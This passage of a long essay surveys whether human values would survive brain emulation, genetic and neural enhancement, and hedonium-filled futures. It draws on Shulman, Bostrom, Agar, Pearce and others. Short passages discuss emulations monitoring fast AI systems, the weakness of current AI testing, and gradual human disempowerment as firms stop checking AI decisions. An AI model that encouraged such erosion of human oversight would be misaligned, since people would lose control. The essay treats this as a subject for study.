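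The willingness to die would be very valuable economically. People do their best work for only part of the day, and they get tired, bored and distracted. Suppose someone works eight hours out of 24 and averages 60% of their best pace, so that they achieve a fifth of what they could if they were always at their peak. An employer could save an emulation in its best state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. In this hypothetical case, the same hardware would yield five times as much work. Shulman estimates that output might multiply severalfold on any task that takes less than about an hour. Members of a superorganism would cooperate with this arrangement, whereas self-interested emulations would try to escape.

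Deletion would also let a superorganism experiment. It could teach thousands of copies by different methods, or alter their simulated brains in different ways, then keep the best copies and delete the rest. Most alterations would probably damage the mind or make it ill. A group that could accept such losses would learn much faster than one that couldn't.

Shulman thinks people could live like this without becoming monsters. Some already believe that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, a view he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. To them, deleting a copy and starting another from last night's backup might seem no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer favoured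 the view that the person dies. Other people might accept deletion for the sake of a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death.

Selection could then strengthen the attitude. An emulation that cared about its future copies but not its siblings would still want those copies to care about one another, because they would then do better as a group.

Shulman also imagines two states that could destroy each other, where whichever struck first would lose 90% of its own population in retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe, but the members of a superorganism would see the losses as part of daily life, because the superorganism could replace the lost copies as soon as it had the hardware. Selection would then have removed each person's strong wish to go on living, a value few of us would think to list.

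Yet loyal copies might also make it easier to end the competition. Copies of a trusted person could staff a police force or an inspection team, each running too briefly for its loyalties to change. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could form joint teams to enforce a treaty, and many superorganisms together could build a singleton. Shulman concludes that emulation makes unrestrained competition less likely but increases the danger of a singleton with bad values. He suggests choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, since later generations may inherit their values.

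In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson presented Shulman's paper as a supporting argument for MIRI's expectation that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. But Shulman's reasoning can also work with many competing groups, provided that their members are willing to die.

### Would emulation before AI be safer?

Early in the debate, many researchers at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute thought it would probably be safer if emulation came before human-level AI. A world run by copies of people seemed more likely to go well than one run by a machine whose designers had cared mainly about getting it to work. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon drew on joint work with Shulman to make a more limited case, that a world with emulations would not be stable but that emulations might help people build safe AI.

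Fast emulations could study alignment or monitor AI systems that think too quickly for biological humans to follow. A partly corrupted human mind might still leave a future with some value, whereas a badly misaligned AI might leave none. But humans, unlike a paperclip maximiser, are capable of malice, so an emulation could also create a future worse than one with no value.

The first emulations might also be unrepresentative of humanity. Early scans would be dangerous and would destroy the original brain, so volunteers would tend to be unusually tolerant of risk. Emulations that tried to make themselves more intelligent by trial and error would have to accept creating many damaged copies. This would favour people who weren't troubled by such damage, and they would be poorly suited to guarding human values.

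Some critics object to emulation research itself. Neuroscientists would probably be able to reproduce parts of a brain, such as the way the cortex learns, long before anyone could emulate a whole person, and AI companies could use these parts immediately. A project that stalled close to full emulation could therefore speed up AI without producing a trustworthy mind. Researchers might make this problem worse by using machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge. It is easier to train a component that works than one that works as a human brain does, so the result could become more capable but less human.

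Some kinds of brain research are riskier than others. The cortex seems to use much the same learning method throughout, and scientists already have a lot of data on small pieces of it. Innate drives, including whatever makes people compassionate, seem to depend on many small, very different groups of cells elsewhere in the brain. A map of those cells might help researchers design an AI with better motives, and would probably do little to make AI more intelligent. Someone who opposes research on the cortex's learning rules could therefore consistently support mapping those cells.

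*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that the danger and the benefit are both small. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI arrives would make that AI arrive only about a day sooner. It also expects emulation to take at least about a year after human-level AI arrives, because some steps are physically slow. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before an experiment can begin. Researchers would then have to test the method on mice, and scanning the human brain would take months more.

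Emulations could therefore help with the arrival of advanced AI only if governments halted AI development and waited for them. The essay gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that governments could agree on such a halt, which makes 1% overall. These are rough guesses, and figures several times higher or lower would be easy to defend.

It also gives reasons to doubt that we could trust the result. An imperfect emulation might be "effectively drunk or insane", and even a perfect one would live in circumstances that no human has faced. Researchers can examine a language model's internals and test it at length, whereas they would have much less experience with emulated people. But this is a reason to trust AI more only if the tests of AI are good enough, and so far they are not.

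The critics' fear of speeding up AI can be reconciled with the essay's estimate of a single day. A field of a few hundred people is too small to speed up AI by much, but it is also too small to produce an emulation in time. A programme large enough to succeed would be large enough for the critics' objection to matter. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* describes research into whether to work on emulation at all as potentially very valuable, and 80,000 Hours knows of nobody who does this research full-time.

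### The same pressure on obedient AI

If AI remains cheaper than emulation, emulations will not drive anyone's wages down to subsistence, because nobody will hire them. Even a skilled professional costs only about $200 an hour, compared with $40,000 for the emulation. Better hardware will make emulation cheaper, but it will make AI cheaper too. Emulated people would then be in much the same position as biological people. Their work would no longer be needed, but they might live comfortably on savings or public support.

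Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that gradual disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even without a sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. A government that depends on workers and soldiers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence could weaken.

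This can happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. Suppose one company's managers check every decision their AI recommends, and a competitor's managers don't. If the AI is usually right and the checks are slow, the competitor will grow faster, and before long the first company's managers will stop checking too. The owners may all regret the result, but any company that went back to checking alone would fall behind.

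This is very close to Bostrom's story of the outsourcers, but about a society instead of a single mind. His emulations hand over their arithmetic, then their speech and finally their decisions, because each step makes them more competitive. People could hand over their companies, newspapers and ministries in the same way. They would still be conscious and care about friendship and art, but those values would have less and less effect on what happened around them.

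Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area could cause losses in others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects what people buy and how they vote. They conclude that the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, and that preventing it will take research and policy aimed specifically at this slow erosion. Their argument is weaker where people would notice the problem early and could agree to act. For instance, voters might insist on human judges even if AI judges were cheaper. But rival countries would also have to agree, or be willing to fall behind, the difficulty that led Bostrom to the singleton.

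### Competing now and enjoying it later

Shulman thought competition would favour self-sacrificing copies, but has also argued that it need not destroy competitors' values. An agent that wants a world of happy people can behave exactly like a ruthless competitor until the competition ends, then work towards that world.

His example is a race to settle the universe between a civilisation that wants to fill it with rich and happy lives and a neighbour that wants only to expand. Both send out machines that travel to other stars, build copies of themselves and move on. These machines must already carry a huge store of technical knowledge, so an instruction to create happy lives at the end would add perhaps a billionth to the data, and far less to the total mass. If it slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years,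 which would matter much less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

The argument requires the race to end, because in an endless race even a tiny handicap would eventually be decisive. The available territory is limited because the expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. As the last reachable galaxies fill up, there is less reason to use resources for extra speed, and the patient civilisation can begin to use what it has for other things. Its aims would probably survive the journey, because computers can compare several copies of an instruction and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

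The patient civilisation might still have to defend its territory after the race ended. If a neighbour devoted everything to weapons, the patient civilisation would have to do the same or lose what it had saved. Shulman answers that the distances between stars favour the defender, and that a civilisation under threat could at least quickly use up its resources on what it valued.

His reply works best against the fear that any concern for happiness is a handicap, since the concern puts an agent at almost no disadvantage if the agent can store it and act on it later. The reply works less well for Bostrom's outsourcers, who lose the part of themselves that would have remembered the purpose of the work. It also assumes that people agree on the instruction before the machines leave, but in gradual disempowerment they might have lost the power to give it by then.

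Emulations would find it harder than purpose-built machines to postpone acting on their values without losing them. Engineers could write a distant goal into a probe and check that every copy still had it. An emulated person's goals would instead depend on a brain that changes with use. Someone who worked without rest for a thousand years to enjoy music afterwards might well find they no longer cared for it.

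## Would enhanced humans keep the values they started with?

Enhanced humans would still have parents and a childhood, and nobody could make a billion copies of them in a month, so they would avoid much of the competition that threatens emulations. But enhancement alters the brain that holds a person's values, and someone with an altered brain may judge the next alteration differently than they would have before.

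### What could change, and when

Companies already sell embryo selection to help parents reduce their children's risk of disease, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). They use genetic scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants. Benson-Tilsen works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and strongly favours it. His earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), mentions similar scores for IQ that explain a little over 12% of the variation between people. Such a score has a correlation of about a third with IQ, so moving one standard deviation up the score adds about five IQ points. The best of ten embryos from one couple would gain about five points at most, because siblings differ less than strangers do.

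Larger gains would require germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell that contains many favourable variants. Benson-Tilsen estimates that editing or repeated selection in the laboratory could add 50 IQ points. The main obstacle is that researchers don't fully understand the chemical marks that an embryo's DNA needs for healthy development. The baby would then have to grow up, and Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* (2026) discusses getting help from enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50, which means the 2060s at the earliest.

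Methods that work on adults would skip childhood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for editing genes in adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations (30 to 45 IQ points), because many genes have already had their effect by then and many cells would not receive the edits. Brain implants currently provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Today's electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. He considers existing "smart drugs" too weak to matter. A drug that restored a child's capacity to learn might do more, but he hasn't looked into whether this makes sense.

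A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, who researched enhancement for years before moving to AI alignment, ranked the methods differently. They saw much more potential in implants, partly because the human experiments so far have been very cautious, and thought there wasn't nearly enough time for even one generation of germline engineering.

Nearly all of this is about intelligence. Benson-Tilsen deliberately leaves kindness and conscientiousness out of his definition, and admits that raising only easily measured traits could have a distorting effect. A child with 50 extra IQ points would get their values in roughly the usual way, from ordinary genes and upbringing. Drugs and implants that act on mood could change values much more directly.

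### Good by the standards we have now

Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) makes the best-known case for going much further. He defines a posthuman as someone whose health, intellect or emotional capacities greatly exceed what any present human could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most of us could benefit from becoming posthuman. He sets aside the risks and the effects on society.

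Bostrom's argument starts from what people already want. They install air bags, see doctors and demand higher pay for dangerous work, so they evidently value more years of healthy life. In one survey, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said yes when a later question asked whether reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom sees similar support for sharper minds and deeper feelings, and calls his view a "conservative extension of traditional ethics".

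Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that many people dislike the idea of human enhancement because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a study of California electricity customers, who chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was used to. In that other group, 58.3% preferred their own service, and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

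The reversal test checks for status quo bias. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, the test asks whether lowering it would have good ones. Most people would say no, so they must believe that intelligence is now at a level where a small change in either direction makes things worse. That would be quite a coincidence, and they need to explain it. For some traits, evolution provides an explanation, because a heart that was too large or too small for the body would have been a disadvantage. Bostrom and Ord don't think this works for intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous, but food is now easy to get and surgeons can perform caesareans.

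They also offer a thought experiment for people who worry about the drawbacks of change. A poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Doctors offer a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Most of us would take it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will gradually become cleverer than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would add more poison to stop this. If that result is good, it is hard to see why the same gene therapy would have been bad in a town with clean water.

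This is a strong argument for modest increases in intelligence. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large increases, since a wide range of levels is more likely to contain an optimum. The argument is also much weaker when the change is to a value. If you would object both to caring less about your friends and to caring only about them, you are judging both changes by your present values. Your present balance of concerns will usually look about right by that standard, so your objections don't necessarily show bias.

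Enhanced humans would usually keep the values they started with, but not always. Walters and Palmer, whom Blackford discusses in *Destiny and Desire* (2021), want to moderate the violent aggression in human nature. Many people would agree with them, so people's present values can support some changes to those values.

### Where Agar would stop

The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, but rejects radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond. Running as fast as today's best athletes would be moderate, while running as fast as a cheetah would be radical. John Danaher explains in *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014) that Agar means this as a middle position between transhumanists and people who distrust enhancement altogether.

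Agar thinks radical enhancement would cut people off from what they now care about. In the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, one of his examples, aliens take over people's bodies and minds. The victims keep their memories but lose the capacity for love and ambition, and they are pleased with the result. According to Agar, their later satisfaction gives us no reason to join them, because we have to decide by the values we hold now. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), he writes that there is "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman", or about being a chimpanzee, but that his own values make it a mistake for him to become either.

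He thinks this matters even if a future self doesn't become a monster. We care about Jane Austen's novels because they tell us about people like ourselves, and a far more intelligent mind might find them trivial. If one partner in a marriage became vastly more intelligent, the couple might become more like a parent and child. If both did, their interests might develop in completely different directions.

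In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* (2017), Davies accepts that the argument about relationships has some force but thinks Agar relies too much on the human species. Davies imagines a young radical who fears growing up to be a ruthless capitalist like her father. Ruthless capitalism is entirely human, but she still has a reason to resist the change. Davies thinks the case for resisting depends on how much a person cares about the value they would lose, so someone who cares little about their relationships might reasonably decide that the benefits of enhancement are worth more.

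In his essay, Bostrom imagines the early stages of enhancement, when you give up weekends in the pub with old friends who talk about football and find new friends who discuss things you now consider more important. He presents this as an improvement, but your old friends might see the loss as a small version of what Agar fears.

The likelihood of that loss is disputed. Reviewing Agar's book *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, one critic complains that much of his psychology is speculation. For example, Agar expects people who live for centuries to lose touch with their early memories, but enhancement might strengthen memory too. The reviewer also points out that Romans who feared Christianity and Americans who defended segregation thought they were resisting a radical threat to their values. Agar can answer part of this, because he doesn't claim the loss is certain.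 As Danaher explains in an article for the IEET, a technology think tank, Agar argues only that radical enhancement could undermine a person's identity and that it would be wise to avoid the risk.

### Is it only more education?

School also changes what people want, and it estranges some of them from their families. According to Rubin's (2008) review of *Enhancing Evolution*, the philosopher John Harris argues in the book that enhancement has the same goal as education, so if one is good, the other must be too. Bostrom similarly compares enhancement to growing up. Adults have far greater mental powers than infants and care about different things, but nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up.

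Agar replies that most children want to grow up. They love their toys, but they also look forward to doing what their parents do. This wish gives the future adult some authority over the child, which is why parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army. An adult who has no plan to become posthuman needn't defer in the same way to a posthuman self who would find their marriage worthless.

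The comparison with education works well for embryo selection. A gain of five IQ points, or even 50, would leave most people within the existing human range, and we know roughly what people in that range are like. Very clever people are not noticeably less attached to their friends or children. A society of them would be new, but their values would probably be recognisable.

The comparison with teaching works less well for a device or drug that alters motives, because a teacher mostly gives a pupil reasons and examples, which the pupil can later reject. Some patients who receive deep brain stimulation for illnesses such as Parkinson's disease develop new traits and wonder whether these are their own or come from the device. Brennan discusses these cases in *Weak transhumanism* (2023) and replies that the patients only wanted relief from their symptoms, whereas people who sought enhancement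 would expect their minds to change and could prepare for it. Preparation might well make the change less disturbing, but it wouldn't make the new motives any closer to the old ones.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a related objection, that children can't reconsider their genes in the way they can reconsider their upbringing. Harris answers in *Getting better all the time* that children can't consent to vaccination or to being left unenhanced either. This is a good reply when the change prevents cancer. It is less convincing when parents choose a child's temperament, because the choice may also determine whether the child approves of it.

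### Gandhi and the pills

Agar accepts moderate enhancement, so people could get around his limit by accepting one moderate enhancement, getting used to it, and then accepting another.

A thought experiment about Gandhi shows how someone's values could change in small steps. Yudkowsky pointed out that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them to happen. Scott Alexander popularized a version in which each pill makes Gandhi only 1% less reluctant to kill and earns him a million dollars, which he could spend on good causes. Gandhi might accept the first pill, since it hardly makes him dangerous, but he would then be slightly less opposed to killing when he considered the second.

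Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gandhi always values the money from one pill at 0.6. By his original values, taking *n* pills does *n*²/100 of harm in total, so the first few add very little and each pill adds more than the last. If he could fix the number in advance, he would take 30, because the 31st adds 0.61 of harm for 0.6 of benefit. He would refuse a deal to take all 100, because the harm would be 100 and the benefit only 60.

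But each pill also takes away 1% of the weight he originally gave to harm. By the 31st, he gives harm only 70% of its original weight, so the 0.61 it adds feels like 0.43 and he accepts. The 51st adds 1.01, but by then he cares half as much, so it feels like about 0.5. No later pill seems worse to him. He takes all 100, choosing each one freely and carefully by the values he has at the time.

If Gandhi knew he couldn't stop himself later, he would refuse the first pill, even though taking 30 and stopping would leave him better off by his original values. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to commit in advance to a stopping point, with a penalty for going past it that he will still care about when he gets there.

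The example depends on the pills weakening the value that Gandhi uses to judge them. Thirty small improvements to his eyesight would not weaken it. Better reasoning might even help him notice the pattern and stop taking the pills. The danger is greatest for changes to sympathy, mood and attachment, and for gains in intelligence so large that they alter what a person finds worth doing.

Bostrom lists conditions under which a person would most clearly survive enhancement as the same person. Two of them are that the changes are gradual and that the person chooses each one freely and competently. Gandhi's pills satisfy both. Agar uses dementia to make the same point about gradual change, since dementia is no more welcome when it arrives slowly. Bostrom's condition that people keep "many" of their basic desires gives more protection, but someone could meet it and still lose the desire that mattered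 most.

Brennan defends the stepwise route. He would limit each enhancement to a moderate change from the person's own starting point, and would give some before birth or in early childhood, before the person has settled values to lose. Society would wait about a generation between steps and decide democratically whether to take the next one. No individual would change radically, but people many generations later might be radically different from us. Brennan accepts that they might care about us as little as we care about *Homo erectus*. He thinks we can see this loss as part of progress, and that people could stop if the results were bad.

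The Gandhi example undermines that last safeguard. People would stop only if they still thought the results were bad, and each generation would judge by the values the previous step had left it with. Brennan's long pauses would help if they let older and less altered people take part in the decision. Writing the original reasons for caution into law might also help, though later generations could repeal the law. Blackford also favours small steps, and observes that we are already somewhat open to changes in our own values. We therefore shouldn't treat every difference between the first generation and the last as a failure.

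### Cleverer people before cleverer machines

Some people who fear AI want to enhance humans first. Benson-Tilsen believes that nobody alive can work out how to build a very powerful AI that leads to a good future, and that the problem needs people about seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would be that capable naturally, so probably nobody ever has been. He calls enhancing people to that level "the only way forward for humanity", but he doesn't want to go beyond it because each additional change to the way humans develop adds risk.

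He thinks the potential for value drift is "much higher" with brain emulation than with the other methods he discusses. Those methods all modify a working human brain, whereas the makers of an emulation would have to build one from scratch. An enhanced brain also has to fit inside a skull, which limits how fast its abilities can outgrow everyone else's. He sees many risks in germline engineering but believes people could reduce them enough to make it well worth doing.

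Cleverer people might make AI safer, or they might just build it sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, said he had always taken the benefits for granted until several people asked him about this. In the second part he collected every reason he could think of why cleverer people might make the danger worse, though he doesn't believe all of them. AI research often depends on difficult new ideas, so cleverer researchers might speed it up a great deal. They couldn't speed up regulation as much, because it depends more on explaining the danger and giving politicians time to absorb it. Very clever people also tend to like technical puzzles, and AI companies pay well. Those companies might also hurry to finish before the enhanced generation could replace or stop them.

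Timing is an even bigger problem. A child conceived next year would be 20 in 2047. Benson-Tilsen has written an *FAQ* about whether powerful AI will arrive too soon, and in a discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2* he says there is a "quite substantial chance" of having enough time. He also estimates that getting help ten years earlier would reduce existential risk by something like a percentage point, even if AI will probably arrive within 15 years. But he agrees that on short timelines the main hope is to pause or slow AI. At the present speed of AI development, germline engineering seems much more useful during a long pause than as an alternative to one.

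Enhancement would spread slowly, which makes it a poor answer to AI but also makes it less dangerous. An AI company can copy a finished system as many times as its computers allow. But if one baby in ten were enhanced from 2035, enhanced people would be only about 3% of the world's population in 2055. Everyone else would have decades to see how the first of them turned out. Enhanced people would also share almost all of their biology with the rest of us, including whatever makes humans fond of company and novelty, unless somebody chose to alter it.

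Stopping enhancement midway would be easier than stopping AI development, but still difficult. Some critics of enhancement argue that intelligence mainly helps people outdo one another, so nobody would gain if every child had more of it. Bostrom and Ord disagree, since intelligence also helps people find cures for disease, which benefit everyone. But if the critics are even partly right, parents could feel forced to keep enhancing their children after most of them wanted to stop, and governments might feel forced to continue in order to keep up with rival countries.

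Unenhanced people might also lose protection before anyone's values had drifted far. Agar fears that radically enhanced people would have, or claim, a higher moral status, and could treat the rest of us as we treat animals in medical experiments. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that people with better moral judgment might treat animals and humans more kindly than we do. That depends on enhancement improving morals as well as intelligence, but the methods closest to being used select for lower disease risk and higher IQ.

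Using enhancement against AI would mean giving up some of the caution that makes enhancement safer. Brennan's approach depends on taking small steps and waiting a generation between them, while Benson-Tilsen wants people seven standard deviations above average as soon as possible. Agar sees nothing wrong with preferring human children to posthuman ones, but he would say "go for it" if posthuman children were the only way to avoid the apocalypse. A long pause in AI development would leave more time for caution, but the first enhanced generation would then be among the people deciding when to end the pause.

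## Would a universe built for pleasure be a success?

Unlike enhancement and emulation, which might erode human values by accident, some other futures on Lila's list would deliberately discard most of those values for the sake of happiness. People have proposed filling space with happy simulated people, redesigning living things so that they never suffer, and converting matter into hedonium. These plans differ greatly in how much of human life they would preserve.

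### Happy people on computers

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live on the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. With very advanced technology, each star might support 10⁴² computing operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. That would be enough for about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would forgo 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who distrust simulation, Bostrom also assumed 10¹⁰ biological humans around each star, and the loss was still more than 10¹³ lives a second.

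Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these figures seem to call for the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction wastes all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that later writers mostly use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, not from delay.

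Bostrom's answer is different if we care only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. They benefit only if progress arrives before they die of old age, so we have to balance speed against safety. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supposes that superintelligence would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would lengthen the average life unless the chance of it killing everyone exceeded about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, more than the 40 they would otherwise have. In a discussion of the paper (*Optimal timing for superintelligence*), he said he would not argue that this narrow stance is correct.

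*Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* wrongly attributes to Bostrom's paper the statement that a 1% chance of bringing the simulated future forward by one second would have astronomical utility. In the paper, Bostrom values a one-second acceleration at 10²⁹ lives. In a separate passage, about whether people alive today might live to enjoy the results, he says that a 1% chance of an astronomically large good could still be worth an astronomical amount. It is fair to combine the two, since 1% of 10²⁹ is still 10²⁷ lives, but Lila's paraphrase omits Bostrom's conclusion that safety should take priority over speed.

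The paraphrase also groups Bostrom's simulated people with hedonium. In the paper, these people have experiences like ours, and Bostrom says the argument works equally well for someone who values relationships, character and beauty. Apart from running on computers, their lives could be human in almost every respect.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce has argued since his 1995 online manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative*, that technology should abolish suffering in all sentient life. In an interview with Raal (2025) in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce put the present range of human feeling at −10 to +10 and proposed replacing it with +70 to +100. People would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly, and a fall from +95 to +70 would serve the purpose that pain serves now. They could keep their friends, their projects and most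 of their preferences.

Pearce considers doing this with genes, drugs or electrodes, and he prefers genes. Electrodes have hurt the whole subject's reputation. In experiments, rats that could stimulate their own reward systems pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour and neglected everything else. Pearce (2026), in *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, argues that we can learn little about bliss from these rats. The brain has partly separate systems for wanting and liking, and the electrode mostly stimulated wanting, so the rats may have been desperate rather than happy. When deep brain stimulation works for severe depression, patients go back to their jobs, friends and hobbies, and they don't spend their days craving more stimulation.

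Some critics compare Pearce's plan to an AI that raises its score without doing its task. He answers that an AI's reward is an imperfect stand-in for what its designers wanted. This will persuade people who think feeling good is the point of life. Others may say that joy at a friend's recovery is valuable partly because the friend has recovered. Pearce's plan preserves that connection, since the recovery would still raise your mood. The hardest cases are grief and guilt. A parent whose child had just died would fall to +70, far happier than anyone has ever been, and many people would think something had gone wrong.

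Pearce blames most opposition to abolishing suffering on status quo bias. He imagines us meeting an alien civilisation that abolished suffering long ago, and doubts that more than a few of us would urge the aliens to bring it back. This is a good test of whether people value suffering for itself, but a weaker test of whether anyone will carry out the plan to abolish it. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* considers it unlikely that our robot descendants would care enough to do so, even if the engineering is possible.

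### The case for hedonium

Hedonium would preserve much less. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its only goal might produce it by simulating minds in euphoria and removing whatever the euphoria didn't need, such as memory, perception, planning and language. The AI could simulate the rest crudely, look up the results of repeated calculations instead of redoing them, or let many minds share the same machinery. *Hedonium is AI alignment* argues that aligned AI should aim for hedonium, and offers the more attractive image of a universe tiled with devices that each simulate an enlightened monk at peak bliss. But the simulation would include the monk's memories and monastery only if his bliss depended on them.

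*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* points out that people who like the idea of simulated lives usually imagine quite human lives, in which people meet, learn and make art. There is little reason to expect a search for the most pleasure to produce such lives.

EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits the term to Carl Shulman, who made the utilitarian calculation in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). Living things produce very little pleasure or pain for the energy available to them. If pleasure counts equally wherever it occurs, and a civilisation spent even a modest share of a galaxy's energy on hedonium, everything that happened to humans and animals would be negligible in the total. Shulman called the opposite material, which yields as much pain as possible, dolorium. On this view, the value of the future is roughly the amount of hedonium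 times its pleasure per unit of energy, minus the amount of dolorium times its pain per unit of energy.

Shulman expects a given amount of energy to produce as much pleasure as pain. Pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals because a fatal injury reduces an animal's number of offspring by more than one mating increases it, but designers of artificial minds would have no reason to copy that imbalance. So if 1% of a galaxy's energy went to hedonium and 0.1% to dolorium (invented figures), the future would be enormously good by this standard, whatever happened to the other 98.9%. Shulman concludes that even quite weak benevolence might be enough to produce such a future.

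Knutsson replies that the machinery for pain might take fewer resources or be easier to build, even if it ran just as efficiently. A commenter under Shulman's post raised the more worrying possibility that if a powerful group wanted hedonium, its rivals could threaten to make dolorium unless it gave up resources. A future with much of one might then also contain much of the other. There might instead be little of either, because competition works against wireheaders. Shulman's argument shows how much is at stake for a hedonist (someone who thinks that only pleasure is good in itself), but it leaves open who will control the energy.

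### Nozick's machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You would float in a tank, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people say they would refuse to spend their lives in it. Nozick took this as evidence that we want to do things and to be in touch with reality, as well as to feel good. If he is right, hedonism is false, and a universe of hedonium lacks much of what matters.

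Pearce attributes part of the reluctance to morality. He thinks it would be wrong to retire into the machine while other people need help, but he sees no problem with it once our duties are done, and says he would love to enter one in his old age. Attachment to the life we have may also explain some of the reluctance. If you learned that you had been in the machine since birth, you might not want to leave. But this reply doesn't successfully defend hedonism, because you might stay for the people you knew there even if life outside would be more pleasant, and then you would be choosing something other than pleasure.

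Pearce's own plan largely escapes the objection, because people with a higher range of moods could still live in the real world. He also thinks their happiness could be as varied as they liked. Hedonium would have neither variety nor contact with the real world. A hedonist can answer that monotony is bad only because it bores people, and hedonium can't be bored. It also has no beliefs, so it can't have false ones. This answer will persuade anyone who already thinks boredom and false belief are bad only because of how they feel. Yudkowsky, who put our dislike of repetition near the top of his list of fragile values, would see the absence of boredom and belief as what has gone wrong.

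The objection does not necessarily make hedonium worthless. Carlsmith, who rejects some philosophical arguments for hedonism, has defended hedonium against people who speak of it with disdain, partly on the grounds that they have never felt anything like it. As Pummer (2017) notes, most people who believe in several basic goods accept that pleasure is one of them. How much they should value hedonium depends on how the goods combine. If the goods add together, enough pleasure can make up for the absence of friendship and knowledge, but if they multiply, like the factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, any amount of hedonium has zero value.

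### Would it feel anything?

All of this assumes that hedonium feels pleasure. Bostrom's AI would use any shortcut that its definition of pleasure allowed, so a mistake in the definition could ruin the whole project. If it took ten independent shortcuts, each with a 5% chance of damaging or removing the feeling, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, suggests a way this could happen. A process whose symbols refer to nothing real may lack something that a genuine mind has, so copying a description of a happy state many times might not create more happiness.

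One answer is to keep more of the mind in hedonium, since a system may need a sense of itself and some contact with its surroundings before it can enjoy anything. That would make hedonium bulkier and reduce the pleasure per star, but the total could still be huge.

More fundamentally, Pearce asks why the activity of 86 billion neurons adds up to one person's experience, when 330 million Americans who talk to one another do not form a single conscious America. He believes that ordinary digital computers can never achieve this unity. If he is right, Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated people would have no unified experience, and the future that sounds most human would contain less of it than a small colony of cheerful animals. His view of consciousness is unusual, and he calls it a conjecture. He also admits that nobody knows what pure hedonium would be, and thinks that specks of separate pleasure would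 be very different from large unified minds.

Lila's post makes a related argument about reward functions, the rules that score how well an agent is doing. If we called a post-human happy whenever its score was high, because it was too strange for us to question, we would also have to call a paperclipper happy whenever it made paperclips. Few people think a universe of paperclips would be wonderful. For those who do, Lila imagines an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain", and asks whether it matters which way it is set.

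The mathematics supports Lila's view. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the agent's best course of action, provided the agent can't affect how long it collects rewards. Multiplying by 1.5 and adding 85 turns Pearce's range of −10 to +10 into +70 to +100. This is encouraging for Pearce because it suggests that degrees of bliss could guide behaviour as well as pain does. It also means that we couldn't tell from the scores or the behaviour where pleasure begins.

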